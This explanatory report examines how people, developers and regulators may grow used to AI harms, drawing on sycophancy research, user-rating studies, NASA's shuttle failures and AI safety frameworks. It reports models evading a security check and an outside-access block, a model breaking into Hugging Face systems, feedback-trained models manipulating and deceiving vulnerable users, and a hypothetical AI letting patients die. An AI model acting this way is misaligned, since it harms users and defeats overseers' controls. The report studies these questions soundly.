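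Surveying the same people repeatedly, in a panel study, could help show whether exposure to deepfakes or tolerance of them came first. If people who saw many deepfakes one year were more lenient the next, even after allowing for their earlier views, that would be consistent with drift. If lenient people went on to watch more deepfakes, tolerance may have led to the exposure.

Reading about a wrongdoing even once slightly softens people's judgment of it, so a panel survey that repeats its scenarios could cause some of the drift it is meant to measure. Researchers can rotate equivalent scenarios and compare the panel with people who have never taken the survey.

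An experiment that randomly assigned exposure should have everyone judge new examples of the practice, and it would have to be large. If the exposed and unexposed groups differed by 0.12 standard deviations, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 1,090 people in each:

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.12² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection.

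Showing participants sexual deepfakes of real people would be unethical. With milder material, researchers could reduce exposure instead, for example by hiding filtered faces in the feeds of half the participants for several months. They would need to assign the amount of exposure at random. In their ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues largely left that amount to participants. Li and colleagues note that the conditions the trial did assign had no significant effects on the outcomes measured.

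#### Ageing, period and generation

Generational replacement is hard to separate from ageing and from changes that affect everyone at once, since a person's birth year is, give or take a birthday, the survey year minus their age. Suppose that each has a steady effect on how harshly people judge a practice:

harshness = a × age + p × survey year + g × birth year

Now add any number k to both a and g, and subtract it from p. The extra terms are

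k × age + k × (survey year − age) − k × survey year = 0

so the predictions stay exactly the same. The same figures could mean that everyone is becoming more lenient, or that people become more lenient with age and each generation starts out more lenient than the last. Collecting more years of data does not solve this. A panel shows that individuals have changed, but not whether ageing or the times changed them.

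Sudden shifts are easier to interpret. If people of all ages become more lenient in the same year, neither ageing nor generational replacement can explain it. When a technology reaches some places before others, researchers can also compare people of the same age in the same year who have had different amounts of exposure to it.

### A filter, a deepfake and a companion

The table applies the four tests to one use of each technology, as far as the evidence allows.

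| Test | Posting a face with a hidden beauty filter | Watching a sexual deepfake made without consent | Confiding in a chatbot every evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does measured harm stay high? | Short-term harm to some users' self-image, long-term harm unknown | Serious harm to the people shown | Mixed evidence |
| Do comparable unexposed people still object? | Unknown | Many people who barely know the technology object, but without a matched comparison | Unknown |
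| Do those who bear the harm accept it? | Unknown for viewers | Victims generally do not | Many users do, but may have adapted |
| Does acceptance survive learning how it arose? | Untested | Untested | Untested |

It is unclear whether acceptance of the beauty filter is harmful drift or justified. Researchers could start with the last test by showing people exactly what a filter like Bold Glamour changes in a face and asking whether they still think it is fine to post the result without disclosing the filter.

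The deepfake is easier to judge, because the people shown did not consent and are seriously harmed. A viewer's acceptance of it is therefore unjustified even if drift did not cause it. Some viewers may never have thought the deepfake was wrong, in which case exposure did not weaken their judgment.

Chatbots are the hardest case because the person who may be harmed also enjoys using them. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study in which repeated conversations with a sycophantic AI, one that flatters users or agrees with them too readily, affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with human company. After such conversations, a user may sincerely prefer the chatbot to friends, partly because the conversations made time with friends less rewarding.

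According to Nussbaum, Elster thought adaptive preferences would reverse easily when circumstances change, while preferences based on learning would last. Researchers could therefore offer lonely chatbot users regular company, such as a weekly club, and see whether they still use the chatbot after a few months. Those who stop probably relied on it for lack of anything better. Those who continue may have learned that it suits them, though a few months might be too short to break a habit.

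## Can user feedback reveal harms that users have grown used to?

User feedback can reveal sudden failures and harms that people come to regret, but it is a poor guide to harms that they don't notice or have come to like. In a study of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, users gave worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They may have liked such conversations from the start, so this doesn't show that their standards had drifted.

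The answer matters for iterative deployment, because companies that release AI systems in steps need people to keep reporting harm.

### The case for releasing AI in steps

OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) to arrive in a sudden jump. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that on this view, developers could only practise for its arrival by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI did this when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model.

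The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Releasing a system shows how people use and misuse it outside the laboratory, and gives society time to adapt.

People can adapt to a harm by learning to protect themselves, as a bank does when it stops accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity because software can copy voices. They can also adapt by ceasing to mind the harm. OpenAI is aware of this danger, since it lists "shifts in dominant values and societal norms" among the harms that AI might cause. But its case for iterative deployment includes no way to tell whether people have learned to protect themselves or have just stopped minding.

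OpenAI also has a commercial reason to release its models. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, argued in an August 2026 OpenAI newsletter that better models bring in more users and revenue, which pay for the computing power to build the next ones. According to the same newsletter, the company had slowed some of its most advanced training runs to work on safeguards, and was applying those safeguards earlier in training. OpenAI therefore also corrects models before release.

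Iterative deployment assumes that news of harm reaches someone who can act on it. Users can signal harm through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, complaints, cancelled subscriptions and votes. Staff who monitor the system, outside researchers, journalists, courts and regulators can also find harm. These groups may still notice a harm after users have stopped noticing it, but only if they look for it.

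### A failure that OpenAI caught

The best evidence for the policy comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). OpenAI had given some staff limited access to a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. It got past a block on outside access in one case and evaded a security check in another. The company's tests had not revealed this behaviour.

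OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the whole task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks. This is OpenAI's own account, but it describes iterative deployment working as intended.

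These failures differed from a slow change in users. The model broke explicit instructions that stayed the same throughout, and it did so within a single task, leaving a record of its actions. The staff who reviewed that record had not changed themselves, and they could solve the immediate problem by switching the model off. But when a person gradually comes to rely on a chatbot's moral advice, nobody breaks a rule, and each conversation may look fine on its own. The person best placed to report the change is also the one who has changed, and the company can't undo that change by switching the model off.

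Some of the model's actions also looked acceptable one at a time, and the problem was visible only in the sequence. OpenAI responded by monitoring whole tasks instead of single actions. To catch harms to users this way, a developer would have to follow people through months of conversations.

### What users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to such monitoring, though it studied single conversations. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, looking for any that could leave a user "disempowered", meaning that the user's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

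Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is scrubland. It might distort their value judgment by pressuring them to rank economic needs above a forest they care about. Their actions might be distorted if they ask the AI to write a public comment and submit one that misstates their position.

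A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated that potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a forgiving standard on a four-level scale, since "mild" counts as close to "moderate".

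The researchers separately examined conversations in which users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

| What the AI may distort | Example of a severe case | Approval when the potential was moderate or severe | Approval when distortion seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | Above average | Above average |
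| Value judgments | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Above average | Well below average |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of the December conversations, or about one in 1,300. But if people had 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, 76,000 of them would fall into this category at that rate. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

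Some users sent a message that the AI had drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The last column of the table shows that these users tended to give a thumbs-down, so a company reading the ratings would learn that something had gone wrong. But users who had adopted a false belief tended to give a thumbs-up, and most of them still held the belief.

The contrast results partly from the method, because the researchers often identified distorted actions by looking for signs of regret. Someone who regrets a message a week later may never return to the conversation to say so, so ratings probably miss many regretted actions too.

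#### A rising trend with several explanations

Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 to see whether the problem was growing. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The researchers could not establish why. People increasingly used Claude for risky topics such as relationships, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change of topic can't be the whole explanation. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it took months, and a new model alone should cause a sudden jump. Users may also have grown more comfortable with Claude and more willing to confide in it or ask it for advice. This explanation is the closest to normalization drift, though growing trust can be reasonable.

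The people who leave ratings may have changed too, a possibility that Sharma and colleagues raise. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 ratings in late 2024 include 500 about plain errors and 20 about conversations with potential for distortion, or 2%. A year later, better models have reduced the ratings about errors to 200, and everything else is the same. The 20 ratings about worrying conversations are now out of 700, or about 2.9%, so the rate has risen by more than 40% although no user has changed.

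### Ratings that train the next model

User ratings can reinforce a harm as well as miss it. If a company trains its models on ratings, and the models change what users like, users' later ratings will reflect the change. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine this happening in radiology. Young doctors learn to read scans from an AI's annotations, while their senior colleagues get out of practice. Both groups confirm the AI's suggestions, and it learns from their confirmations. The doctors and the AI would agree more and more while missing the same errors.

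There is good evidence that ratings can make a chatbot worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which uses reward signals to score a model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

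A small group of users tried OpenAI's update before its release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later described the decision as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

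The episode supports both sides. OpenAI took only about three days to recognise the problem once the model was in general use, and user feedback was among the signals it watched. But the flattery had increased suddenly, so people could compare it with the chatbot they had used the week before. If it had increased by the same amount over two years, fewer of them might have noticed.

#### How much flattery do people like?

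People seem to prefer mild flattery to either bluntness or gushing praise. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people talk to either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict from their past. On a seven-point scale, those who used the sycophantic chatbot became about one point more convinced that they were in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers about 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

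The researchers checked that this chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did. In the version published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) asked people to judge replies about personal and workplace conflicts, ranging from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". They rated neutral or affirming replies higher in quality than critical or sycophantic ones. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an ordinary chatbot had the highest average scores for satisfaction and trust (4.41 and 4.26), while a deliberately objective one scored 3.76 and 3.73.

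If these results hold more widely, a company that trains on ratings will tend to produce a chatbot that flatters people a little. Users would reject a chatbot that flattered them as much as the GPT-4o update did, which limits the damage, but they probably wouldn't complain about milder flattery.

Averages can hide worse treatment of a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A tester who sampled 50 of these users at random would have about a 36% chance of meeting no vulnerable ones (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Real users are more varied than simulated ones,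 and companies also use other reward signals, so the study shows that such targeting can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

#### Do chatbots change what people want?

Experiments suggest that chatbots can change what people want, at least briefly. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person for the next such conversation, even when they had not chosen the AI the first time. An existing preference for AI therefore can't explain the result alone. But people made the next choice right after the conversation, and the preference might have faded within days. The researchers then ran a month-long experiment with OpenAI to test for a lasting change.

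A longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), found that three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot made spending time with people seem more tiring and less rewarding. A user affected this way might well rate the chatbot higher because human company had become less attractive.

No study has followed the complete cycle, in which a model trained on ratings changes its users and their new ratings then shape the next model. The protests over GPT-4o show parts of this cycle. VentureBeat reported that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users organised under the hashtag #Keep4o and praised the older model's tone and emotional responsiveness. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later said that feedback from these users had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

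OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that figure counts people on the free service, who could no longer select the model, it understates its popularity among those who could. The campaign #keep4o (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users built their own versions.

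Users had become attached to GPT-4o, and their feedback influenced its successors. However, their protests don't show that the model had changed what they wanted. Some missed it for creative work, and others may always have wanted a warm chatbot and only found one in 2024. They were also not defending the April 2025 update, which OpenAI had withdrawn within days.

### Which Bob should the AI please?

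*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what follows when an AI can change the preferences its developers train it to satisfy. Standard methods assume a fixed reward function, R, that scores each action. Carroll and colleagues replace it with R_θ, where θ stands for the person's state of mind, including their beliefs, emotions and preferences. The same action can get a different score when θ changes.

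In their example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first and scores the experience at −100. But seeing them turns him into a believer, and from then on he scores them at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, then showing him conspiracy theories at every one of H steps gives

total score = −100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

The AI breaks even after two steps and gains overall from the third. An AI trained to maximise Bob's ratings as he gives them would therefore convert him, and every rating after the first would be excellent.

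It is tempting to fix this by choosing more carefully whose ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, four of which appear below.

| Rule | What the AI does | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Count Bob's view at each moment | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead | Later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Count only his final view | Converts him, even if it plans only one step ahead | His first objection counts for nothing |
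| Count only his initial view | Leaves a sceptic alone, but keeps a believer a believer | He can never change his mind |
| Act only if every possible Bob would be at least as well off as without the AI | Does nothing | It may rule out useful help as well |

All eight have flaws. Asking Bob again later doesn't solve the problem either, because once he believes conspiracy theories, he will say he wants more of them. User feedback raises the same worry in practice, since a company can keep collecting new ratings and never learn that its product changed the people who give them.

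After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that this will help with some harms but not others. Clickbait gets more clicks today but erodes users' trust in the site, so a company that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. In Bob's case, however, the AI gains more from converting him the further ahead it plans. Someone who has come to prefer a flattering chatbot to their friends could be satisfied with it for years.

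As with adaptive preferences, calling the change harmful requires a judgment about what is good for Bob, which the equations don't provide. The same numbers could describe a man who hates exercise until an AI persuades him to try it, and who then loves it.

### Preference or drift?

The high ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study show what users liked at the time, which doesn't establish drift. People liked having others agree with them long before chatbots existed. Some of the conversations may also have been helpful, since a person in distress may benefit from clear instructions. Sharma and colleagues themselves suggest that the ratings might reflect a robust human desire to defer. The study also didn't compare these answers with others that the same users might have rated even higher.

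If using a model has changed people's taste, they should now approve of answers they would once have disliked. Researchers can't detect this from ratings of new conversations, because the model and the topics change as well. They would need to have the same people rate the same conversations more than once.

| What researchers could measure | If users liked it all along | If use changed their taste |
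|---|---|---|
| The same people's ratings of a fixed set of answers, before they start using a chatbot and a year later | About the same both times | Higher for flattering answers the second time |
| The same ratings from people assigned at random to a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot | No difference between the groups | Higher in the sycophantic group |
| Ratings after several months without the chatbot | No change | May fall back towards the original level |

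A blind choice between chatbots would also work. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a separate test in which participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, labelled only as models A, B and C, and picked a favourite. Researchers could repeat such a test with the same people after a year to see whether their favourites had changed.

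Even a clear change in users' taste would not prove harm. To test for harm, researchers could ask users to rate advice again a month later, when they know how it turned out, and check the new ratings against evidence other than the users' opinions. If the advice was about a quarrel, for example, researchers could ask the other person whether the two had made up.

### What developers use besides ratings

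Developers supplement user ratings with other checks. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests, has experts talk to it, and asks people inside and outside the company to try to make it misbehave. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let users volunteer for early trials, and block a release over worrying behaviour even when ratings are good. Anthropic uses a preference model, a separate system that learns to predict which answers people prefer and scores the chatbot's answers during training.

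Sharma and colleagues tested one such preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and looked at which answers the preference model favoured. Selecting those answers did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. This is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but the preference model still didn't reliably discourage such answers. The prompts were artificial, and the system that classified the answers was sometimes inconsistent.

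Written rules give developers a standard that doesn't change with users' tastes. OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. That rule already existed when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, but the company had no test to enforce it. Companies can also rewrite their rules, so written rules only help if the people in charge of them don't grow used to the harms too.

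Developers still lack a good way to see how a person changes over many conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, and they studied the trend using conversations that users had rated because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. That limit protects users' privacy but removes the record that might show a gradual change. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers to share a year of conversations and take part in regular interviews, though these volunteers may not be typical of people who confide in a chatbot.

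## Do companies and regulators hold their standards still?

Written rules protect people from drift only if those who write and enforce the rules don't drift too. AI companies have both loosened and tightened their safety rules since 2023, but mostly through open decisions rather than through drift. Regulators have become stricter about AI, usually years after a harm became known.

### How NASA got used to a fault

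On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas at a joint in one of its booster rockets. In the hours before launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). It was 36°F (2°C) at liftoff. The company's managers had overruled the engineers under pressure from NASA, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

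The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find that managers had broken the rules. Instead, the records showed that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it. Vaughan called the process that led to the accident the normalization of deviance. It ran in rounds of five steps:

1. A sign of danger appeared, such as a damaged O-ring on a booster that had come back from a flight.
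2. NASA officially recognised the danger.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. NASA officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

Each time, people compared the damage with what they had accepted the time before rather than with the original design, which allowed no O-ring erosion, so the standard shifted without anyone deciding to change it. O-rings had been damaged on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, and every safe return seemed to confirm that the shuttle could tolerate the damage.

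The worst warning came in January 1985, after a shuttle had stood on the launch pad for three unusually cold nights. Hot gas had eroded the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second, the backup. Engineers realised they needed data on how cold affected the seals. But the backup was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida, so the work had low priority. A year later, the engineers who wanted to stop the launch had no test results to support them.

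Senior officials relied on the same engineers for their information, so they did not step in. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy" in *System Effects*, although nobody was hiding anything and everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings. Safety staff heard about a problem only if engineers had already classed it as serious.

NASA repeated the pattern with foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. In October 2002 a large piece hit and damaged part of a booster. Managers set a deadline for dealing with the problem, then postponed it until after Columbia's next flight. On that flight, in early 2003, foam damaged Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its way back, killing another crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had come to accept the foam in the same way as the O-rings. That finding is not quite independent support for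 Vaughan, because she largely wrote the chapter containing it, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

Hindsight also makes such stories look neater than they were. *Rasmussen and practical drift* cites two safety researchers who doubt that departures from procedure usually lead to disaster. Sidney Dekker argues that these departures may come before safe outcomes as often as before accidents. Erik Hollnagel thinks the drift is normally towards success, as people learn to handle uncertainty. The loss of two shuttles shows how accepting a fault can end in disaster, but we can't tell from two cases how often it does.

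### "It worked last time"

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Language models don't always follow their instructions, and an attacker can hide new instructions in a web page or email that a model reads, a technique called prompt injection. Rehberger argues that companies nevertheless let models take actions with real consequences, and gradually drop human checks because nothing has gone wrong so far. In a passage quoted by Willison, he writes that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

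The comparison with NASA is apt because an AI system that nobody has attacked yet looks just like a secure one. But companies may also have a sound reason to relax their checks, which is that newer models resist attacks better. The way to distinguish the two cases is to find out whether a company tested its system before removing the checks or just went a year without an attack. Rehberger identifies the danger of treating a lack of attacks as proof of security, but doesn't measure how many companies have done so.

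### OpenAI's rules, before and after

Safety frameworks are easier to check because companies publish them with dates. In them, a company states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The table compares the first version of OpenAI's framework (OpenAI, 2023) with the *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025).

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
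| Ability to persuade people | Tracked | No longer tracked |
| Condition for release | Risk score of "medium" or below with safeguards in place | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| When development must stop | Risk is still "critical" with safeguards in place | The model is "Critical" and OpenAI has not yet specified good enough safeguards |
| One way to count as "Critical" in hacking | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects, without human help | Does the same in many well-protected critical systems |

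The new definition for hacking is stricter because a model no longer has to defeat all software to count as Critical. The change to the release condition is harder to judge. Fortune reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but OpenAI measured that risk with safeguards in place, so even the old rule let it release a dangerous model if the safeguards were good enough. The revision replaced that limit with a broader judgment by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and the company's leaders can reject that judgment.

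#### Why persuasion went

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework listed persuasion alongside biological weapons. OpenAI would have rated a model Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The 2025 version covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be felt immediately or have no feasible remedy.

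OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems needed society-level solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

Most cumulative harm fails this test by definition. If a chatbot slowly changed what millions of people believed, nobody would feel the harm immediately, and in theory someone could still put it right. The framework is therefore least likely to cover the kind of harm that people are most likely to get used to.

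thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had also left persuasion off its list of risks for further research. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Fortune that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems approached them. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named thought the change reasonable, since persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than a weapons attack.

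New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change, because OpenAI cited no finding that models were less persuasive than it had feared. Habit doesn't seem to explain it either, because OpenAI wrote and published new criteria, whereas NASA's engineers never realised that their standard had moved. Competition might explain it, but that is unproven. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, though the company said automation had helped it strike a good balance. OpenAI was not alone in demoting the risk. Some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft code for the EU's AI Act had made tests for disinformation voluntary.

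#### Measuring against rivals

The 2025 framework also explicitly allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has done this, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its own safeguards, keep them stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk.

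These conditions rule out a secret or sudden collapse in standards, but they may still allow a slow one. Suppose each adjustment raises the risk by 5%, which a company might not consider meaningful. After ten adjustments, each compared only with the one before, the risk would be 63% higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). NASA made this mistake by comparing each flight with the last. OpenAI could avoid it by comparing every adjustment with the risk in a fixed year.

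#### The first "Critical" model

OpenAI first had to apply its highest threshold, Critical, in 2026. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical for hacking. A different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of its hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September. The company released Astra broadly two days later, 27 days after the first warning (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

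OpenAI took several precautions in those weeks. It had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the break-in, and it did not restart a large training run until 28 August. It trained Astra to refuse more attempts to trick it into hacking. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of these attempts, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI now requires closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing power. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face.

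OpenAI may not have kept every promise in its framework. Its 2025 rule was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards, but it resumed smaller-scale work while it was still raising its requirements for larger runs. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August, eleven days after it first said that Astra might have reached Critical.

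The new precautions followed test results and a real break-in, so evidence is a good explanation for them. OpenAI decided to release the model based on its own judgment of its safeguards. That judgment may have been right, but a company with a finished product has a strong reason to conclude that its safeguards are good enough.

### Anthropic drops a promise, then delays a model

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards.

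This argument from competition is serious, but Anthropic already had rivals in 2023 and could have made it then. Either Anthropic had become less hopeful that others would follow its example, or its promise had become harder to keep as its models approached the point where the promise might apply. Neither is drift in Vaughan's sense, because Anthropic knew it was changing its standard.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and no promise required it, which counts against the idea that Anthropic had simply stopped caring about the risk. The practical effect may be small, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous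 capabilities by a median of two to three days.

A voluntary delay also gives outsiders less to rely on than a promise does. Under the old commitment, critics could have compared Anthropic's conduct with its written condition for a pause. Now the company decides each time whether a delay is worthwhile.

### Slow regulators

Regulators act mainly on complaints, visible events and precedent. Complaints are scarce when victims stay silent or users are content. Visible events can bring a fast response, as when Grok undressed women in images it posted publicly on X. Precedent also helps, and Italy's data protection authority was able to restrict the companion app Replika in February 2023 because it could apply existing data protection law. Where no existing law fits, regulators usually have to wait for legislators to pass one.

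The table shows how long it took to get a binding rule after a harm, or an official worry about one, became public. Norway's rule on retouched bodies is a proxy for rules on filters, though it covers only advertising.

| Practice | First public harm or official action | Binding rule in force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty filters, Norway | 2019 | July 2022 | About 3 years |
| Sharing sexual deepfakes, England and Wales | Late 2017 | January 2024 | About 6 years |
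| Publishing sexual deepfakes, US federal law | Late 2017 | May 2025 | About 7½ years |
| Making sexual deepfakes, England and Wales | Late 2017 | February 2026 | About 8 years |
| AI companions, California, counted from Italy's action | February 2023 | January 2026 | About 3 years |
| AI companions, California, counted from the first US lawsuit over a death | October 2024 | January 2026 | About 14 months |

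The length of the delay depends heavily on the starting date. California took 14 months to regulate AI companions if the count starts with a widely reported death, or nearly three years if it starts when officials in another country raised concerns. For filters, the count starts with Instagram's temporary ban on surgery filters, which shows that the company was concerned but not that anyone had proved harm.

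These delays alone are not evidence of drift. Surveys found strong disapproval of sexual deepfakes throughout the later part of the wait, and legislators are slow even when nearly everyone agrees. The table also leaves out every harm that has never led to a rule. If the drift hypothesis is right, the effects of drift would mostly be among those missing cases.

Regulators of advanced AI also face NASA's problem of structural secrecy. If a regulator learns about a model's behaviour only from its developer, it will hear about the problems the developer considers serious. The developer could leave out a problem without meaning to mislead, because its staff have seen it many times and no longer think it worth reporting.

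### Would a smaller disaster prompt action?

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe expect a "warning shot", a lesser disaster that makes the public and governments act in time. They have a point about politics, since governments find it easier to respond to a failure that has already happened than to justify strict rules against a danger nobody has seen. Amodei once wrote that much more significant action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

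Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks people will come to accept such events unless they already understand the danger. She imagines an AI that manages intensive-care equipment and decides to let patients die to save costs and suffering. The first hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on an explanation or lost interest, and the next case seems less alarming because they have heard of one like it before.

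A deeper difficulty with near misses is that one person can conclude that disaster was close while another concludes that the system coped. NASA took the second view of the scorched joint in 1985 and of the foam in 2002. But it grounded the shuttle over other faults, including a cracked fuel duct, when engineers could see how the fault could lead directly to the loss of the shuttle. Near misses may therefore work best as warnings when experts already agree on what would have happened next.

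Companies and regulators have a better record after actual disasters. Barlow points out in *AI’s ‘SolarWinds Moment’ Will Occur; It’s Just a Matter of When* that the 2008 financial crisis led to tighter bank regulation, and the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to safety improvements across the industry. Three Mile Island is the more hopeful example because the 1979 partial meltdown changed how the industry worked even though it caused no immediate deaths.

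But reforms may not last. After Challenger, a presidential commission told NASA to create an independent safety office with authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office without giving it that authority, and local safety teams still got their funding from the projects they were meant to check. Budget cuts and outsourcing undid other improvements before NASA lost Columbia.

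These examples are also a biased sample. People study near misses that came before a disaster and tend to forget those that led someone to quietly fix the problem. Nobody seems to have a fair count of how often each happens.

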